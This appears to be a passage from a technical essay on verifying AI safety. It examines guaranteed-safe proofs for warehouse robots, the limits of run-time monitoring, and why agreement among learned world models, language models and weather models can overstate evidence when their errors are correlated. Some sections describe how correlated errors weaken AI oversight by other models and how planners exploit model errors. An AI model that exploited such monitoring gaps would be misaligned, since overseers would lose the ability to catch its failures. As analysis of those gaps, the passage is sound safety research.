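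Observing the predicted safety record directly would take too long. The robots would have to complete about three million shifts without an injury before we could be 95 per cent confident that the injury rate is below one per million shifts. Conditions may also change in the meantime. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles and then drive more aggressively around them. Warehouse workers might similarly start walking closer to the robots.

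Lehtinen's indirect confirmation is quicker. The assumptions behind the safety proof also imply that the robot will stop within 0.9 metres of the point where the scanner detects someone, which the engineers can test in an afternoon. If the robot passes, the result supports the braking assumption and, through it, the prediction that nobody will get hurt.

If the floor is sometimes wet, each emergency stop at a random time and place might have a 0.1 chance of revealing it. Suppose that any stop would reveal a simulator error, and that 20 stops all go as predicted. These results rule out the simulator error and lower the probability of a wet floor from 0.01 to about 0.0012, so w0 falls from 0.02 to about 0.006. Most of that is the 0.005 for everything else, which the stops did not test.

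The observations have to depend on the same assumptions as the proof. A model might predict the robot's route and battery level almost perfectly, but that would be little evidence that it is right about emergency braking. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the research, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a model is safe to use. An error at any stage, from observation to the update after an action, can lead to an unsafe decision.

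### Searching for a collision

Engineers who doubt that agreement confirms anything can still use the models to look for failures. They can let the braking rate vary from its assumed value of 4 and have the verifier search for rates at which the robot hits someone. The search finds collisions at every rate below about 3.5. The robot can therefore lose only about an eighth of its braking before it becomes unsafe in the models, so the engineers know to measure the braking rate.

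The engineers can also slow the robot to 1 metre per second, at which the same 2.5 metres are enough for any rate above about 1.3. If they have tested wet concrete and are confident that the rate never drops below 1.5, a new proof for that whole range removes the 0.01 for wet floors from w0. This proof lowers the bound because it covers a possibility that the five models left out, but it depends on the slower speed and the tests on wet concrete.

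A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the verifier checks only the possibilities in the model. For possibilities outside the model, Ammann proposes run-time monitoring, in which software compares incoming observations with the world model and flags any mismatch. If the monitor catches nine in ten model failures before anyone gets hurt, the contribution of w0 falls from 0.02 to 0.002.

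They are hard to catch in time. A gentle stop does not show how hard the robot could brake, and a dry patch of floor may be wet an hour later. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of language-model agents, finds that run-time monitoring is the only approach developers have demonstrably put into production, but that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

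*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends guarantees that cover only a short time. The verifier need only prove that, over the next few steps, the system will stay in a state from which a simpler backup controller can make it safe. This is easier to prove than safety over a whole shift. But if the robot's backup controller also works by braking, it needs the same grip on the floor as the main controller.

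## Agreement among learned world models

Many AI systems learn their world models from recordings instead of using equations an engineer wrote. A neural network, a program with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, predicts what happens next from the present state and an action. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the recordings. Developers often train several networks and trust a prediction more when they agree. This seems to meet Orzack and Sober's demand for data, although the networks usually all learn from the same data.

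### How developers build and use an ensemble

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* describes the usual method, the deep ensemble, which dates from 2017. Developers train several copies of one network design on the same data. Each copy starts from different random numbers and receives the data in a different random order, so training may lead it to a different solution. Some developers also give each copy a different random sample of the data. In 2018 Kurtland Chua and colleagues used such ensembles in their planning method, PETS.

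Let fₘ(s, a) be the next state that member m predicts when a system takes action a in state s. With M members, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the ensemble's prediction μ and its disagreement u as

μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ fₘ(s, a)
u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

The hope is that plentiful data will force the members to agree, and that where data are scarce their random starts will leave them free to differ. A planner can then avoid unfamiliar situations by subtracting a penalty from the reward r that it expects:

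r̃ = r − λu

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *MOPO* (2020) used a penalty of this form to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Its u was not disagreement, but the largest standard deviation that any member predicted for its own output. Newer methods keep the formula, including *MOBODY* (2025), which has seven members. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the theory behind the penalty calls for the distance between the predicted and the real dynamics. Nobody can observe that distance, so every version of u is a substitute for it.

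### Braking on ice

Suppose a car company records thousands of stops on dry roads, at temperatures between 5 and 25°C. It trains five networks to predict stopping distance from speed and temperature, then runs them on a stop from 15 metres per second. The car decelerates at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and at 1 on ice.

| Road | Five predictions (m) | Mean | Standard deviation | Real distance |
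|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 15°C | 16.0, 16.0, 16.1, 16.2, 16.2 | 16.1 | 0.09 | 16.1 |
| Icy, −5°C | 15.7, 15.9, 16.1, 16.3, 16.5 | 16.1 | 0.28 | 112.5 |

Temperature made almost no difference to the recorded stops, so every network learned to give it almost no weight. The networks' disagreement triples on the icy road, which correctly suggests that those predictions are less reliable. But all five predictions are about 96 metres too short, an error roughly 340 times their standard deviation.

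A penalty doesn't solve the planner's problem. If the planner keeps a gap equal to the mean plus ten standard deviations, it leaves 19 metres on ice, which is too short. To leave enough, it would have to add 341 standard deviations, and it would then leave 47 metres on a dry road, where 16 is enough. Only someone who had already measured braking on ice would know to choose 341.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a real test with the same outcome. Networks learned the function 1/r² over one range of r and then predicted it outside that range. An ordinary ensemble had an average error of 2.42, but its ratio of disagreement to error was only 0.09. Networks of this common type extrapolate in straight lines, and here they all did so in the same direction. The paper calls this "consensus without competence". Another ensemble, with the correct rotational symmetry built in, stayed accurate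 at new angles, but its error at new values of r was 4.88, higher than the ordinary ensemble's.

### One set of recordings

Like the astronomers' model of eclipses, a learned model depends on the world through its data. If cars had taken longer to stop on dry roads, the recorded distances would have been longer, and so would the predictions. Agreement about dry roads is therefore more than derivational robustness. But the networks would have predicted about 16 metres on ice no matter how far real cars slid.

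Even on dry roads, the evidence counts only once. Let D be the recordings and H a claim about braking. Each network depends only on D, the design that all five share, and random choices that have nothing to do with roads. For someone who already knew everything that D implies about H,

Pr(H | D and the five predictions) = Pr(H | D)

If the recordings multiply the odds on H by 10, five networks that learned from them do not multiply the odds by 100,000.

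Real engineers are not logically omniscient and cannot tell just by looking at thousands of recordings whether they support H. Training one network helps them find out what the data support, as a derivation helps an ecologist find out what a model's core assumptions imply. Training a second network from a different random start tests whether the answer depended on the start. In the earlier debate's terms, the random start is an auxiliary that varies, while the data, the network design and the training target stay fixed. Giving each network a different sample of the recordings also tests whether a few unusual stops produced the result. Neither change tests whether the result depends on the absence of ice in the recordings.

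Members of an ensemble can also agree when the data leave a question open. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that with enough training, the spread of an ensemble's predictions can fall below the real uncertainty. Suppose the recordings leave two equally likely possibilities for a certain kind of bend: cars skid there 99 per cent of the time, or 1 per cent of the time. In an ensemble that reflected this uncertainty, half the members would predict 0.99 and half would predict 0.01. But the usual training target rewards each member for predicting 0.5, so they all converge on that value. An engineer who looked only at disagreement would conclude that the networks had learned the bend well and that skidding there was a matter of chance.

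### How well disagreement predicts error

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a published world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The network has five output branches, and training penalizes the robot's controller when they disagree. Singh compared the model's predictions with 20 separate stretches of recorded walking. For predictions 100 steps (two seconds) ahead, disagreement among the branches ranked the predictions by error almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated model.

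Singh would have had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 for predictions one step ahead and by 31 for predictions 100 steps ahead to reach 68 per cent, so no single value of λ can correct the penalty. One cause is that the five branches share 89 per cent of their parameters. Five separate networks were twice as well calibrated, though still far too confident. All these results come from familiar conditions. The recordings are simulated and contain a single gait on flat ground, and the published model may have been trained on them.

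*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compares familiar and unfamiliar conditions using five networks that differ in their random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a controller performing the task, and 0.027 when the actions were random. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that errors outside the data are typically highly correlated with an ensemble's uncertainty. The two findings may concern different distances from the data. *The Intervention Gap* found that the correlation weakened gradually as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from the training data.

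### Planners that find the errors

A planner makes shared errors more dangerous because it searches for actions with good predicted results, and some actions look good only because the model is wrong about them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures this by carrying out a planner's best plan after every round of its search. In 61 problems on one task and 21 on another, the search found a plan that worked and then replaced it with one that failed. In every case, the model predicted a better result for the failing plan.

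An ensemble can prevent this if some of its members give the bad plan a low score. In *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot did much better when the planner scored each plan by the ensemble's more pessimistic predictions than when it used the most optimistic one. If four members give a bad plan 9 out of 10 and the fifth gives it 2, the lowest score exposes the problem, but if all five give it 9, none of the scores does.

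Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measured how much error such members share. In each situation they ran 128 candidate plans in a simulator to find out which were really best. They then compared versions of a world model that differed only in their training seeds. On the best tenth of the plans, between 0 and 28 per cent of the error was not shared by two versions. The figure was 20 per cent for one model on a task called PushT, which means that the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.8. By the formula used earlier for climate models, three such versions are equivalent to 1.15 independent ones, and adding more versions cannot raise that number above 1.25.

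Suppose a planner chooses among 100 equally good plans, using a model that misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan the model overrates most, and the overestimate averages about 2.5. If the planner averages the estimates from three versions of the model whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure falls only to 2.3. With unlimited versions it would be 2.2.

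Averaging still helped a little. On PushT, a planner that combined three versions and penalized their disagreement succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for single versions and 89.3 per cent for a single version that searched three times as many plans. Versions trained by different procedures shared less error, and combining them gave a larger average gain on all six pairs of model and task, although none of the six differences was statistically significant by itself. All the versions began from the same published model, so networks with separate random starts might share less error.

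Some shared errors don't affect the choice of plan. If a model underrates every plan by the same amount, the best plan still ranks first. The same networks whose predictions are 96 metres off on ice can correctly predict that stopping from 20 metres per second takes about 1.8 times as far as stopping from 15, because that ratio is the same on both surfaces. *Wrong Together* (2026) finds a similar difference among language models that simulate human users. Disagreement among the simulators was better at identifying bad estimates of the difference between two conditions than bad estimates of an absolute level, where it doesn't reveal a bias they all share. A safety claim is usually about a level, such as whether the car will stop within 30 metres.

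*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when a planner can choose from a large enough set of policies (rules for acting), an imperfect model almost unavoidably ranks some pair of them in the wrong order. Averaging five imperfect models produces another imperfect model, so the result also applies to ensembles. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out serious ranking reversals.

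A penalty for disagreement can even make a system less safe. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a distance sensor that could not detect everything. Without a penalty, 26 per cent of runs ended in a collision. With a strong penalty on disagreement within an ensemble of models, the figure was 34 per cent. Disagreement correlated only weakly with danger (about 0.1), since a robot can predict very accurately that it is about to hit a wall. When Wang instead penalized plans that brought the robot close to an obstacle, collisions fell to 1 per cent. A penalty based on a small network trained on past collisions reduced them to 14 per cent. Wang expects disagreement penalties to work better where a robot can observe everything that matters.

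### The same mistakes from different companies

Models from different companies can share errors, though probably fewer than copies of one network do. The largest comparisons are of language models, which predict text rather than the effects of actions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

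Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. It rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues worry about this because developers increasingly use one model to check another.

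Random guessing is too low a baseline for agreement, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question has three wrong options and models that err choose them 70, 15 and 15 per cent of the time, two models with nothing in common will still choose the same wrong answer in about 54 per cent of the cases where both err. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for tempting options and still finds that differences in how developers made two models help to predict how often they fail together. Someone who relies on agreement is misled just as much when models share an error because of a tempting option as when they share it because of a common data set.

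Two later studies report error correlations directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares event forecasts by models from three companies, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models that judge which of two answers is better. The table lists them beside the world models. The last column shows how many independent models a pair is worth when their errors are averaged. The studies measure errors differently, so the comparison is rough.

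| Pair of models | Error correlation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| World models on PushT, different seeds (Lu and colleagues) | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| World models on PushT, different training procedures (Lu and colleagues) | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Forecasts from different companies (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Leading judges from different companies (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.42 | 1.41 |
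| A leading judge and an open-weight judge (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.07 | 1.87 |

Errors were about as correlated between leading judges from different companies as between judges from a single company, Google, where the correlation was 0.40. Pairing a leading judge with an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, reduced the correlation far more than pairing leading judges from different companies.

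Even these figures can understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.46 between pairs of models in a group of 15 leading models. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicts that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11 per cent of the questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3 per cent. For a safety case, the chance that all the models fail together matters more than the average correlation between pairs.

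### Record heat

Weather forecasting has a real counterpart to the icy road. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which had all learned from the same reconstruction of past weather. The 2020 data included 162,751 heat records, counted separately for each place and time, that exceeded anything in the 1979 to 2017 data. All three models tended to underestimate these temperatures, and the error grew with the margin by which the record was broken. They also tended to make errors on the same events. A leading physics-based model did better, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that the AI models may have learned shared biases from their common data.

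Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, offer a different explanation. Developers often train single-forecast models to minimize squared error, and the best forecast by that standard is the average of the possible outcomes. If 35°C and a record 41°C are equally likely, the best forecast is 38°C, which is too low whenever the record is set. Wessel and colleagues therefore tested AI models that produce a range of forecasts. On heat records in 2022, these clearly beat the physics-based ensemble of the European forecasting centre. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the AI model WeatherNext2.

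Zhang and colleagues expected AI models of this kind to have similar trouble, because they learn from the same historical data. The later result suggests that some of the error the models shared may have come from training them to give a single forecast. It also shows that the members of an ensemble built on physical equations can all agree on a wrong forecast.

### Converging on reality or on the data

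In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a more hopeful explanation of why models agree, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike because they approach the same statistical model of reality. If so, capable models would agree because they represent the same world accurately, just as good thermometers agree when they measure the same temperature.

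Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested the idea on networks that predict what happens in five simulated environments. They gave the networks different image-processing components and checked whether pairs of networks represented the same situations as similar. Networks with components from three transformer-based families mostly became more alike during training, but those with an older design called ResNet did not. The ResNet version also planned poorly, solving 26 per cent of PushT problems while the others solved 68 to 90 per cent, so its weakness or its design could explain the difference. All the networks learned about the same environments, so the test cannot separate convergence on reality from convergence on shared data.

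Researchers also disagree about how much convergence there is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the original evidence, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the challenge. Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Correcting for this removed most of the growth in overall similarity, but larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the overall trend, so the question remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a modest reading, in which the models converge on the structure that generates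 their observations.

That structure includes the instruments. Suppose every speedometer in the car company's fleet reads 10 per cent too high. Networks that learn from the recordings will all find the same relation between speed and stopping distance, and their representations may be very similar. But given a true speed of 15 metres per second, they will predict a stopping distance of 13.3 metres instead of 16.1.

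Training a second group of networks on data from another company's cars, which have different speedometers, would reveal the fault, but comparing the original networks more closely would not. If both groups predict 16.1 metres, a fault in one fleet's speedometers cannot explain their agreement. If one group predicts 13.3 metres, the networks in the first group agreed because they were trained on the same data.

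Two models that track reality will agree when they are right, but tracking reality does not explain why they would choose the same wrong answer. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report therefore suggest that something besides reality also makes models agree. Reality could still explain much of the agreement on correct answers.

### Making agreement worth more

The simplest improvement is to use data from different sources. Suppose one of the five braking networks had been trained on another company's winter recordings and predicted 112.5 metres on ice, while the other four still predicted about 16. The standard deviation would rise from 0.28 to 39 metres. A planner that kept a gap of the mean plus three standard deviations would leave 151 metres, which is enough. If the five networks had agreed despite the different data, their agreement would have been stronger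 evidence for their prediction.

Developers can also test whether the models predict the results in held-back recordings where somebody deliberately changed something. Ordinary driving data may mislead even if they include winter, because drivers who see ice slow down early and brake gently. A network could learn that icy stops are gentle without learning what happens when a car brakes late and hard. A test driver who brakes hard on ice at randomly chosen moments provides the missing evidence. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, the correlation collapsed under random actions, which shows why success on ordinary recordings is not enough.

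Finally, the tests have to cover the conditions in which someone claims the system is safe. Wang recommends comparing any warning signal with real outcomes before a planner relies on it, and disagreement would have failed that check in the arena. Recalibrating the ensemble on familiar data only partly fixes the problem. When Singh rescaled the published robot model's disagreement separately for each prediction distance, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the ideal 68 per cent. But at 100 steps, only 84 per cent of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, rather than the ideal 95 per cent, so large errors were still more common than the model implied.

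A single relevant test can be stronger evidence than agreement among many networks. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.3 to the ensemble being badly wrong about ice. Networks that differ only in their random seeds would agree with probability 0.99 if they were right and 0.95 if they were badly wrong, so their agreement lowers her probability only to 0.29. A measured stop on ice would match the prediction with probability 0.95 if the ensemble were right and 0.01 if it were badly wrong. One match would lower her probability from 0.3 to about 0.004, at least for ice like that on the test track. In the earlier bound on harm, a match reduces the credence that no model is adequate, while adding more seeds barely changes it.
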